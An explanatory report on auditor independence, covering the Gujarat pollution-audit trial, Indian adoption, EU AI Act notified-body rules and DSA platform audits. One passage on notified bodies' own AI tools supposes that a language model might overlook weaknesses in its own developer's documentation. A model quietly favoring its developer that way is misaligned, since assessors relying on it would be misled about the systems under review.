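Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, while back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors' readings clustered just under the limit but back-check readings did not, so the cluster can't be explained by plants cutting pollution just enough to comply. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. This suggests that auditors often wrote down a safe number without measuring anything, saving themselves money as well as protecting the client.

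Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80% and reduced the average gap between auditors' readings and the back-checks by nearly 70%. Some false reporting remained, as the 39% in the table shows.

Audit firms that worked in both groups reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants in the new system, so the result cannot come from better firms joining that system. A stricter version of this comparison, which subtracts the back-check from each reading, finds a difference in the same direction, but it is not statistically significant, partly because far fewer readings had a back-check.

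About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, many of which were still over the limit.

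Those plants risked the most from honest reports. The regulator threatened a plant with closure or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, compared with under 10% where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit.

The size of the reduction is uncertain. Part of the reduction comes from a few control plants with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues consider the extreme readings genuine because those plants had long records of violations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28%, which sounds more precise than the underlying estimate. The economists also calculated a benefit of $7,300 per plant for a cost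 of $1,300, but they call these figures tentative, and the cost covers pollution control equipment but not the expense of running it.

### What the trial cannot separate

Plants in the new system received the first three parts of the package together, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test them one by one. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some parts would work alone. Without checks, auditors could accept a higher fee without doing better work. With back-checks but no random assignment, plants could still choose lenient firms, so auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee does not cover the cost of measuring has good reason to invent the numbers.

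The effect of the bonus is easier to isolate because the bonus started a year later. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. Auditors probably became more accurate in response, although any other change that affected only these plants at the start of 2010 could also explain the jump.

There is also tentative evidence that firms began to report more accurately at control plants after a recent back-check at one of them, presumably because they realised that someone might check their work there too.

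Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the result. Taking and analysing the samples added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. An average auditor who switched from inventing readings to taking them would have earned slightly less, so the threat of exposure must have mattered. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), whom Duflo and colleagues cite, similarly found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

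### A simple model of leniency

A small model helps to explain why the parts of the package reinforce each other. It is illustrative, and the figures below are invented. Suppose that an assessor must decide whether to pass a product that deserves to fail. Leniency pays when

r × V > p × L

where r is the added chance of losing the client after a fail, V is the value of the client's future fees, p is the chance that someone exposes the leniency, and L is the assessor's loss if that happens.

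Let r = 0.4, V = €500,000, p = 0.02 and L = €5 million. Leniency saves the assessor an expected €200,000 in fees (0.4 × €500,000) and carries an expected penalty of €100,000 (0.02 × €5 million). The assessor therefore gains by being lenient, even though exposure would cost it ten times what the client is worth. It would be indifferent if the chance of exposure were 4%.

Each safeguard works on one of these four terms. The new values in the table are also invented.

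| Safeguard | Term changed | Gain from leniency (r × V) | Expected penalty (p × L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | €200,000 | €100,000 |
| Random assignment and a pooled fee | r falls to 0.05 | €25,000 | €100,000 |
| Three-year limit on using the same firm | V falls to €150,000 | €60,000 | €100,000 |
| Ban on selling the client other services | V falls to €200,000 | €80,000 | €100,000 |
| Back-checks on one assessment in ten | p rises to 0.1 | €200,000 | €500,000 |
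| Heavier fines or liability | L rises to €15 million | €200,000 | €300,000 |

Some safeguards are weaker than they look. Rotating individual auditors barely changes V, because the firm keeps the client. Compulsory liability insurance protects victims, but it can lower L for the assessor, since the insurer pays part of the damages. Raising fines also stops working once they exceed what the assessor owns, so a small firm may respond more to a higher chance of exposure than to a larger penalty. The chance of exposure can be very low, as it was at PIP.

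A partial reform can also leave the main incentive in place. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required companies to pay for their ratings up front. A company could no longer refuse to pay for a bad rating, but it could still choose another agency next time, so r would have stayed high.

The model leaves out at least two things that mattered in Gujarat. Auditors saved money by not measuring, which adds a term to the left side of the inequality and makes leniency attractive even if r is zero. This is why the fixed fee had to cover the real cost of an audit. The model also treats each client separately, but a lenient auditor may attract new clients, and a strict one may earn a reputation that clients will pay for. In a companion paper, the same four economists found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices even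 under Gujarat's old system. The premium was clearly too small to keep most reports honest.

### Evidence from Italian town halls and credit ratings

Italian mayors used to choose the auditors of their own municipal budgets. A 2011 law replaced this with random assignment as part of an austerity package. The rest of the package applied immediately, but each municipality switched to a random auditor only when the sitting auditor's term ended, according to *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement* in Accounting Today. Researchers could therefore compare municipalities that had switched with those still waiting.

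Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, used this staggered start and found that random assignment broke the connections between auditors and mayors. Municipalities then ran larger budget surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they became better able to raise taxes. The improvement lasted and was larger where mayors were most likely to have captured their auditors before the reform.

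The Italian reform comes closer than the Gujarat trial to testing random assignment alone, but the study of it measures the health of budgets rather than the accuracy of auditors' reports. The effect was larger where auditors had more expertise, which Vannutelli interprets as a possible trade-off between bias and information. A mayor who chooses the auditor may pick a friend or someone who knows the town's finances well. A lottery prevents both, and so loses expertise unless the pool contains only competent auditors.

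Research on credit ratings tests the V in the model more directly. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The model predicts this, although companies that bring in more business may differ in other ways too.

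They also cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who studied one credit rating agency's ratings of bundled debt. The team that monitored existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the team closer to the business side, and the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same company, so separating staff from commercial work may improve accuracy even without a change of ownership, which is the logic behind accredited in-house bodies.

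### Unconscious bias and the limits of disclosure

The model assumes that assessors know when they are being lenient. Two articles by Bazerman, Loewenstein and co-authors, *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997) and *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), suggest that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. An honest auditor may repeatedly give a client the benefit of the doubt and believe that each decision was fair.

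If auditors' bias can be unconscious, penalties for lying and disclosure rules will both miss part of the problem. An auditor who declares a tie to the client still cannot correct for a bias she does not notice. Readers learn that a conflict exists but not how far it shifted the result, so they cannot tell how much to discount the audit. Disclosure still helps a regulator decide which assessments to check, but it is a much weaker remedy for bias than removing the tie.

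The Gujarat trial suggests that auditors can report honestly despite their ties to clients, since the same firms became much more truthful when their incentives changed. But much of the false reporting there was crude, and an auditor who records a reading without taking a sample knows the reading is made up. Unconscious bias probably plays a larger role in judgements, such as whether a company's safety argument is convincing. Random assignment would help with both deliberate misreporting and unconscious bias, because it weakens the auditor's relationship with the client as well as the reward for protecting it.

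### Adoption in Gujarat and the rest of India

Gujarat adopted much of the tested system. 3ie, a non-profit that supported the trial, reports that the regulator approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015 with random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic experts. Since March 2015, software has assigned the auditors, so officials have no say in who audits which plant. According to J-PAL, plants pay a fixed amount for their audits. The regulator was still assigning auditors at random in 2020, according to an office order summarised in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

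No one appears to have repeated the trial to see whether auditors stayed honest. The best later evidence comes from India's Comptroller and Auditor General, the national audit office, which examined audit reports on 26 plants for 2017–18 and 2018–19. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, describes several problems:

- Data in the audit reports did not match the regulator's own inspection reports or, where plants had them, online monitors.
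- Only six reports calculated the total amount of air pollution a plant emitted, and five of those did so incorrectly.
- The regulator did not raise missing data with the auditors.
- The public could not read the reports.

The audit office concluded that these gaps defeated the purpose of the scheme. This is too harsh in one respect because, as the state government pointed out, Gujarat limits concentrations of pollutants, not total amounts. The mismatched data are more worrying, although the readings may have been taken on different days rather than falsified. The regulator was also short of staff. Its posts fell from 728 to about 500 in 2018, while the number of permits it had granted under the main pollution laws had more than tripled since 2008.

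Other Indian authorities have copied parts of the design. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board's *Third party inspection of medium risk industries (Orange category)* (2017) exempted medium-risk plants from routine inspections if they submitted a yearly audit. The board picks the auditor at random and pays it, and the plant pays the board a fixed fee of 15,000 or 25,000 rupees. The circular provides for blacklisting auditors who submit false reports but does not mention back-checks. Odisha's audits also replace routine inspections, whereas Gujarat's were added to them, so Odisha may have fewer chances to catch a false report.

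India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules in August 2025 that require auditors to be assigned at random. The rules bar auditors from having financial or family ties to the audited company and from auditing their own earlier work. But they do not require back-checks, and they leave the payment of fees to later guidelines. One clause also lets auditors take on audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the audited company, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment.

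In Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, the law students Nida Adeel and Viraj Thakur criticise the rules for not requiring the audits to be published and for letting an official's report override an auditor's when the two conflict. At the end of December 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still selecting an agency to run the audit system, so there is not yet much evidence on how the system works.

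### Why the result may not hold elsewhere

The blog post *The plumbing of third party audits* (gulzar05, 2017) argues that the trial tested a system that weak public bodies cannot sustain. Committed research staff supervised the back-checks, and a regulator that struggles with one layer of audits will struggle even more with two. In this view, a test of random assignment and pooled fees without back-checks would have been more useful to officials. Gujarat's later staff shortages support the objection. The Italian results weaken it somewhat, since they suggest that changing who selects the auditor has value on its own.

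Gujarat also started from an unusually bad position, with audits that cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include. European notified bodies have accreditation and much more to lose, so there may be less false reporting to remove. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors can have stronger reasons to protect their reputations in a market with a few large firms, but note that this did not keep reporting reliable in the United States. They also warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran for longer than two years.

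Pollution is easier to check than most things that conformity assessment bodies examine. Another engineer can take a sample at the same outlet with the same equipment ten days later and compare the readings. A second opinion on a medical device's design file could take months, and a disagreement between two experts would not show that either was biased. Paying assessors a bonus for accuracy would be risky in such a field, because they might learn to predict the checker's opinion instead of forming their own.

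Random assignment is also inefficient where assessors need time to understand a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases, so that they have to learn about a new client less often, but this also gives auditor and client more time to become familiar with each other. In specialised fields, the lottery would have to be limited to assessors with the right expertise, and there may be only two or three of them. Proposals to pay AI auditors from a common pool would face the same difficulty.

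Plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because the regulator that received the audit reports could cut off their utilities and sometimes did. Honest audits would have changed much less if nobody had acted on them.

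## Independence rules in AI Act conformity assessment

Most providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU will not need an outside assessor. In the Gujarat trial, by contrast, every plant had an outside auditor, and the question was who should choose and pay that auditor. The AI Act's independence rules for notified bodies therefore matter mainly for biometric systems, such as software that identifies people in a crowd, and for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

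EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, before its main duties for high-risk systems took effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and slow preparation by member states. They did not postpone the rules for notified bodies, which have applied since August 2025.

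### Which systems an outside body examines

Article 43 determines whether a provider needs an outside assessor. The table follows the amended text in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| Type of system | Procedure | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric; provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | Internal control or Annex VII | Optional |
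| Biometric; standards are missing, or provider applies only part of them | Annex VII | Required |
| Other Annex III uses, such as education and employment | Internal control | None |
| AI in products under the EU laws in Section A of Annex I | The product law's own procedure, plus the AI requirements | Depends on the product law |

Harmonised standards are European technical standards that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows them, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standards cover. Common specifications are rules that the Commission can write itself if the standards are late or inadequate.

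Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, then keeps the quality system under surveillance. Under internal control, the provider does the checking itself. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the provider has to assess its quality system only once, with no later surveillance.

Every provider of a biometric system needs a notified body while there are no harmonised standards or common specifications. Once these exist, a provider that applies them in full can switch to internal control, so outside assessment may become rarer. Lawmakers presumably assumed that a detailed standard leaves less to judge. That is true of NIST's algorithm tests, which a government server scores. But a provider that applies an AI standard to its own system may still have to judge whether its training data are representative enough, and nobody else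 checks that judgement.

The Commission can extend Annex VII to other Annex III uses without a new law. It must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The capacity condition could be self-defeating, because few organisations will hire AI assessors for a market that does not exist yet.

A system already on the market when the duties begin needs no assessment until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launches face recognition software in November 2027 could therefore sell the same version to private customers for years without assessment. A substantial modification to an assessed system requires a new assessment. Changes from the system's continued learning do not count if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment.

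### AI in regulated products

AI in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the law on that product requires a third-party assessment. The 2026 amendment narrowed this category by excluding functions that only make a product more convenient or efficient, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. It also excludes products that need a third-party assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference.

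Jacobs and colleagues object that most of these product laws sort products by risk without considering AI. Their starkest example is custom-made medical software whose errors could cause death. Such software can belong to the highest risk class, but medical device law exempts most custom-made devices from third-party assessment, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to AI safety components in those devices. They call this a failure in legislative design that needs urgent correction, but the amendment did not correct it.

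High-risk products do not always need a notified body. The law on toys, for example, lets manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. Before the amendment, it was unclear whether AI in such products counted as high-risk, since third-party assessment was not strictly required. Jacobs and colleagues argued that it should, because part of Article 43 would otherwise have no purpose, and the amended text supports their reading. Manufacturers can still assess their own products, but only if they also apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Until these exist, the maker of a toy with a high-risk AI component will need a notified body.

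Under the amended Act, a notified body that assesses a product with high-risk AI must check both the company's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation. The original Act required only the documentation check, unless the product law also required the quality system check. The Commission's proposal for the amendment would have added the quality system check but dropped the documentation check. Jacobs and colleagues warned that some notified bodies could then approve an AI system without examining it.

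Lawmakers also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which lists products exempt from most of the AI Act. Notified bodies that assess AI in industrial robots will therefore follow the independence rules in the machinery law, not those in the AI Act. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028.

### What Article 31 requires of notified bodies

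The European Commission's *Article 31* entry sets out the conditions for notified bodies under the AI Act. Paragraph 4 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of any other operator with an economic interest in that system, and of the provider's competitors. The general EU template, Article R17, does not mention competitors. It also allows bodies that belong to trade associations if they demonstrate their independence, an exception absent from Article 31.

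The rule on competitors makes more sense as a ban on closer ties, such as owning shares in a rival or being paid to improve its product, than as a ban on every financial tie. The literal reading would be unworkable, because a body that certifies two rival makers of face recognition software takes fees from both and so has a financial tie to a competitor of each client. Lawmakers can hardly have meant to limit each body to one client per market.

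Paragraph 5 bars the body, its top managers and its assessment staff from direct involvement in the design, development, marketing or use of high-risk AI systems. The ban covers all high-risk AI, while Article R17 covers only the kind of product that the body assesses. A body that assesses only lifts therefore could not help develop a hiring tool. But paragraph 5 lists fewer activities than Article R17, which also names supplying, installing, buying, owning and maintaining. The word "directly" leaves room for involvement through a related company.

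The same paragraph prohibits any activity that might conflict with the body's independence of judgement in its notified work, and consultancy in particular. Like Article R17, it does not define consultancy.

| Issue | General template | Medical device rules | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Banned, not defined | Banned for clients, their suppliers and competitors; no links to advisers | Banned, not defined |
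| Cooling-off period | None | Three years | None |
| Rotation of lead auditors | None | Normally after three years | None |
| Staff pay tied to results | Prohibited | Prohibited | No rule |
| Managers' declarations of interest | No rule | Public | No rule |
| Approval of new bodies | One national authority; others may object | Joint assessment with experts from the Commission and other states | One national authority; others may object |

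Article 31 has weaker rules on pay than the general template. It omits the ban on linking pay to the number or results of assessments and the requirement to be free from financial pressures and inducements, keeping only the requirement of "the highest degree of professional integrity". However, a notified body must document how it safeguards its impartiality, and a notifying authority could expect that document to rule out bonuses for issuing certificates. But not every national authority will ask for this, and a body could object that the law does not require it.

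Lawmakers did not copy the medical device rules on cooling-off periods and rotation, perhaps because they worried about recruitment. Many of the people who understand advanced AI work for the companies that build it, and a three-year wait before assessing a former employer would shrink a small pool further. This is a reasonable argument against a long cooling-off period, but a weaker one against rotation, which only moves assessors from one client to another. A narrower rule that barred engineers only from assessing systems they had worked on would exclude few people. European Accreditation's "golden rule" for boat assessors works this way.

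The medical device rules still apply to notified bodies that assess medical AI, so the gaps in Article 31 matter most for biometric systems and for products covered by laws that follow the general template.

### A testing company shared with a consultancy

Suppose a notified body and a consultancy each own half of a company that tests AI systems. A maker of software that recognises banned fans in a stadium crowd pays the testing company to examine its system, then applies to the notified body for a certificate.

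If the testing company only measures and reports error rates, it is not designing anything, and European Accreditation's guidance on consultancy allows such tests under certain conditions. But the notified body would still receive half the profits from the tests, which gives it a second reason to please the customer.

The conflict is more serious if the testing company also tells the software maker to retrain the system on different photographs. Article 31 would clearly prohibit the notified body from giving this advice itself, but it is less clear that the body is "directly involved" when a separate business gives it. That might depend on whether the notified body's managers sit on the testing company's board. The wider ban on conflicting activities is a firmer basis for an objection, since a body that owns half of an adviser cannot easily judge the adviser's work impartially.

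The consultancy might also advise the software maker without the testing company. Article 31 requires independence from other operators with an interest in the system, but the Act defines operators as businesses such as manufacturers, importers, distributors and deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work). A consultancy is not normally one of these. The notified body might still hesitate to embarrass its business partner, and again only the wider ban would apply.

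ISO/IEC 17065 does not settle the matter either. Its strictest prohibitions cover companies that the certifier controls, and a half share without a board majority falls just short of control. The standard's weaker rules on separate staff and joint marketing would apply. The medical device rules are much clearer because they prohibit links to an organisation that gives such advice.

If the notified body subcontracted part of the assessment to the testing company, Article 33 of the AI Act would require the testing company to meet the conditions in Article 31. It would have trouble doing so because it is half owned by a consultancy that advises AI providers. Without a subcontract, the notifying authority could require the notified body to turn away any client whose system the testing company or the consultancy has advised on. The notified body would lose some business, but this rule is simpler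 than measuring the consultancy's influence. It would work only if the authority could see all three organisations' client lists.

### Notified bodies that use AI themselves

The ban on using high-risk AI could cause problems for notified bodies that rely on AI in their own work. Article 31(4) softens the ban by permitting personal use and the use of "assessed" high-risk systems that the body needs for its operations. For example, a body could install a biometric security system that it had certified.

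Suppose a notified body buys software to rank job applicants. Such software is usually high-risk, but its provider assesses it under internal control, without a notified body. If "assessed" means assessed by the notified body that uses the software, the exception does not cover it. If "assessed" means that the system has passed its conformity assessment, the body may use it. The second reading is more sensible, since ordinary hiring software does not make a notified body favour its clients.

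AI tools that are not high-risk may threaten independence more than those that are. An assessor might use a language model to search thousands of pages of technical documentation for gaps. Article 31 does not prohibit this, even if the model's developer is the provider under assessment or one of its competitors. The model might miss weaknesses in its own developer's documents, and the assessor would struggle to notice. Uploading a competitor's documents to the developer's servers could also breach the body's duty of confidentiality.

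The general independence requirement in paragraph 4 may cover some of these cases, but Article 31 does not require a notified body to disclose which AI tools it uses. Sensible precautions would include running such tools on the body's own servers and having a person read a sample of the pages in which the tool found nothing wrong. A notified body should also be wary of selling its testing software to providers, because providers could tune their systems to pass its tests and the body would have a reason to defend software it sells.

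### Supervision and withdrawal of designations

The European Commission's *Article 28* entry lists the same conflict of interest rules for notifying authorities as the general template. The AI Act adds that the authority's staff must have the necessary expertise in fields such as AI and law, including the supervision of fundamental rights.

The Commission and other member states can object to a new body within the same deadlines as under the template. Under the AI Act, the Commission can then decide whether the authorisation is justified. This is a weaker check than joint assessment because officials from other countries see the application only after one authority has approved it.

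The AI Act gives the Commission more power to remove a notified body than the template does. Under Article 37, the Commission can itself suspend, restrict or withdraw a designation if the member state does not take the necessary measures, without first winning a case in the Court of Justice. A provider could still look for a lenient notified body in a country with weak supervision, but that country could no longer keep the body designated for years by failing to act.

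Article 33 adds some transparency by requiring notified bodies to publish a list of their subsidiaries. Its rules on subcontracting otherwise follow the template.

Article 36 protects clients whose assessor loses its designation. Properly issued certificates can remain valid for nine months if the national authority where the provider is based confirms that the systems pose no risk, and if another notified body takes over immediately and finishes its own assessment within 12 months.

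These rules should make authorities less reluctant to act against a large notified body, since its honest clients would not immediately lose market access. But the rules work only if another body has the right expertise and spare capacity. If only two bodies in Europe can assess a given type of biometric system, an authority may still hesitate to remove one of them.

### Biometric systems for police and border authorities

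A provider that uses the Annex VII procedure can normally choose any notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead. For EU institutions, that authority is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

The rule has a limited scope because, among Annex III systems, Annex VII applies only to biometric ones. Software that predicts whether a suspect will reoffend goes through internal control, like most other Annex III systems. Even a provider of biometric software for the police can choose internal control if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications.

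For the remaining systems, the rule removes the usual commercial pressure, because the provider cannot threaten to take its business elsewhere and the authority does not depend on winning clients. But the authority later has to check products that it approved itself, a dual role that the Commission normally considers inappropriate. An authority that certifies a face recognition system and later receives complaints about it may be slow to admit a mistake. It may also face pressure from a government that wants the police to start using the system.

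Outsiders will find it hard to detect such problems because providers register systems for law enforcement, migration and border control in a part of the EU database that only the Commission and the relevant national authorities can read. Articles 28 to 39 do not specify how the conditions for notified bodies apply to a public authority in this role, or who could remove it for performing poorly. Separate teams for certification and later supervision would be a useful minimum.

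### Assessments assigned by the AI Office

The 2026 amendment also takes the choice of assessor away from some private providers. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If one of these systems needs a third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which must entrust the work to a notified body. The body acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the task immediately if it does poor work. The provider pays the body directly.

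This resembles part of the Gujarat reform. The provider can no longer reward a lenient body with its next application, so the body has less to fear from failing a system. But the arrangement has no common pool for fees and no back-checks. The EU regulation also does not specify how the Commission will select the notified body or how high the fee should be. If the Commission accepted the provider's suggestion, the arrangement would achieve very little.

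It will also apply to few systems at first. Most Annex III uses do not require third-party assessment, and the AI Office does not supervise AI in regulated products when the only ground for supervision is that the system uses the company's own model. The main cases will probably be biometric systems from large AI developers and online platforms.

### Why different standards apply to different assessors

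EU law does not prescribe an accreditation standard for bodies that carry out Annex VII assessments. European Accreditation therefore publishes preferred standards, which are not binding but help national accreditation bodies make consistent decisions. For Annex VII it prefers ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers. According to Jacobs and colleagues, this is because the body must assess the technical documentation as well as audit the quality management system, and assessing the documentation is part of product certification.

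Other standards apply to some products because their laws use different procedures.

| Procedure | Example | Preferred standard |
|---|---|---|
| Annex VII of the AI Act | Biometric systems | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Full quality assurance (module H) | Some boats and radio equipment | ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus product knowledge |
| Final inspection combined with module H1 | Lifts | ISO/IEC 17020 and ISO/IEC 17065 |

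Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not show that a body can assess a technical product. European Accreditation therefore adds requirements from the inspection standard, ISO/IEC 17020, to ensure that auditors can also judge the product. ISO/IEC 17020 applies on its own to certain checks on boats and pressure equipment, but these checks do not require a third party, so AI in those products is not high-risk.

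Jacobs and colleagues conclude that these standards suit the assessment of AI. Their overview predates the amendment and so still includes machinery, but the rest of this reasoning holds. However, their conclusion is mainly about competence, and the standards also differ on independence, including how long staff must wait before assessing a client they have advised. Two notified bodies could therefore follow different cooling-off rules when assessing similar AI, depending on the product it is built into. A fixed period in Article 31 would have prevented this.

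If a body applies without accreditation, the notifying authority has to judge its impartiality without an accreditation body's findings, which will be difficult for an authority new to AI.

### Delays in designating notified bodies

In November 2025 the European Commission reported delays in designating conformity assessment bodies under the AI Act. Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, expected designation procedures to begin only after the EU and member states had adopted further implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. On that timetable, no notified body would be designated for medical AI before 2027. Team-NB complained that lawmakers had made little use of almost two years. It would benefit from quicker and simpler procedures, but the official reasons for postponing the high-risk duties support its account of the delay.

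The amendment contains several measures to speed up designation. Where a product law allows it, a conformity assessment body can submit one application for designation under both that law and the AI Act. A body designated under several product laws needs only one additional designation for AI.

Notified bodies for regulated products may also temporarily assess high-risk AI without an AI Act designation. Their existing notification must show that their competence, independence and compliance with the consultancy ban have been checked against Article 31. They must apply for an AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. The recitals to the amendment limit this temporary power to 18 months from July 2026, so it expires about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. It will help manufacturers that want an early assessment, but it cannot make up for designations that are still pending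 when most manufacturers need a certificate.

Notified bodies will probably find it harder to provide the required expertise than the paperwork. Article 31 requires them to have permanent access to technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI. The amendment introduces codes that specify the product law, the kind of biometric system and the underlying technology each designation covers. This should prevent an expert in medical imaging from certifying a facial recognition system. But it divides a small number of specialists into smaller groups, so a provider may find only one or two suitable bodies.

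The Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. If there are too few notified bodies by then, the Commission and member states will be under pressure to delay again or to designate weak applicants. There would also be few other bodies to confirm or challenge a notified body's decision to reject a system.

### The dispute over private notified bodies

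Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), described the draft as "based on and entwined with the New Legislative Framework", the EU's system of product rules. Scholars have objected to private assessors working under contract to providers, and this objection is stronger for AI than for most products. Assessors of a gas tank mainly judge whether it might burst, while assessors of an AI system may also have to judge how much discrimination or intrusion into privacy is acceptable. A private company has no democratic mandate to decide this, and its client has a financial interest in the answer.

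Standards could reduce the assessor's discretion, but they raise a similar problem. Jacobs and colleagues cite Smuha and Yeung's *The European Union's AI Act* (2024) on the dispute over whether technical standards can express fundamental rights at all, and whether the organisations that write them are open and democratic enough. In 2025, the European Ombudsman opened a case on how the Commission ensures that AI standards are adopted transparently and inclusively.

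The arguments for the system are mostly practical. The Commission wanted to avoid making manufacturers of medical devices or lifts go through two separate assessments, so it added the AI requirements to the existing ones. The notified bodies that carry out these assessments already know the products and their dangers. A new public agency would have to recruit the same scarce experts and would probably pay them less.

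Jacobs and colleagues work for the German accreditation body, which has a stake in this system, although they state that the views are their own. The law's use of unsuitable procedures for some AI systems concerns them more than the requirements for notified bodies. In their view, a single examination of a system that is opaque or keeps learning is inconclusive, so an assessor must also examine how the provider's organisation deals with unexpected behaviour and return later to check.

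Better procedures would not remove the assessor's financial interest, and an assessor with no conflict of interest could still miss a great deal in a single visit, as the PIP case showed. But both arguments concern the minority of systems that a notified body examines. When a company sells software that ranks job applicants or grades exams, nobody outside the company has to assess it before it goes on sale. For these systems, an assessor paid by the provider would be an improvement, despite the conflict of interest.

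The AI Office's new role offers a compromise for biometric systems, in which a public authority can select the assessor while private bodies supply the expertise. The Commission cannot extend this arrangement to all biometric systems on its own, because Article 43 gives other providers the right to choose their notified body, and only the European Parliament and the Council can change that rule.

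## Independent audits of online platforms and hiring software

Two laws require companies to hire outside auditors for their algorithms. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms and search engines, and New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Both set rules on the auditor's independence but let companies choose and pay the auditor, much as the AI Act does for most providers that need a notified body.

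### Independence rules for platform auditors

The DSA's strictest duties apply to services that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month. Their providers must identify and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. They must also explain moderation decisions to users and label advertising. Article 37 makes them pay for a yearly audit of their compliance. Auditors assessed 178 obligations in the first round, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*.

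The text of Article 37, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, restricts the auditor's ties to the provider in several ways:

- The auditor may not have sold the provider other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it.
- It may not carry out these audits for the same provider for more than ten years in a row.
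- Its fee may not depend on the result.

When the DSA was still a draft, the Counter Extremism Project (2021), an advocacy group, warned that audit firms might give good results to protect their consulting contracts. The 12-month rule addresses this concern. The months after the audit matter because an auditor could otherwise expect a consulting contract as a reward.

The rule covers only work related to the audit. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets out how to conduct the audits, gives examples of such work, including training, private tests of content moderation and advice on software. The rule does not exclude firms that audit the provider's accounts. Ernst & Young (EY) has long audited the accounts of Meta and of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and it also carried out the first DSA audits of Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. A harsh DSA report could therefore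 put EY's financial audit contracts at risk as well as its DSA contracts.

Ten years is also long enough for an auditor and a client to become familiar with each other, and far longer than the three years Gujarat allowed. But the limit at least applies to the whole firm, not just the lead auditor.

No public authority accredits or designates DSA auditors. The provider must check that a firm is independent before hiring it. The next year's auditor reviews whether the provider followed the rules, but that auditor is usually the same firm, which then has to explain how it stayed objective. Publishing the audit report partly substitutes for supervision. The report must include the contract and a declaration of interests, and providers publish it three months after the audit, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. They may remove sensitive information first.

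### Access to the platform and control of the benchmarks

Before a DSA audit begins, the provider must describe its internal controls and explain its algorithms to the auditor. It must then give the auditor access to its data, test environments, staff and premises, and may not influence the auditor's methods or conclusions. For example, an auditor checking what a video app recommends to a 13-year-old can question the engineers and run tests with simulated accounts.

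But the provider strongly influences what counts as compliance. The Commission's regulation directs auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks that the provider itself uses. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook's benchmark for "frequently" starts at seven violations in a year, after which Facebook blocks the user for 24 hours.

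Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found no instance in which EY told Facebook that it had misinterpreted the law. EY's contract with Meta excluded legal interpretation from the audit. Holznagel argues that auditors may use a platform's metrics but have to interpret the law themselves, since otherwise they audit compliance with the platform's interpretation of the law.

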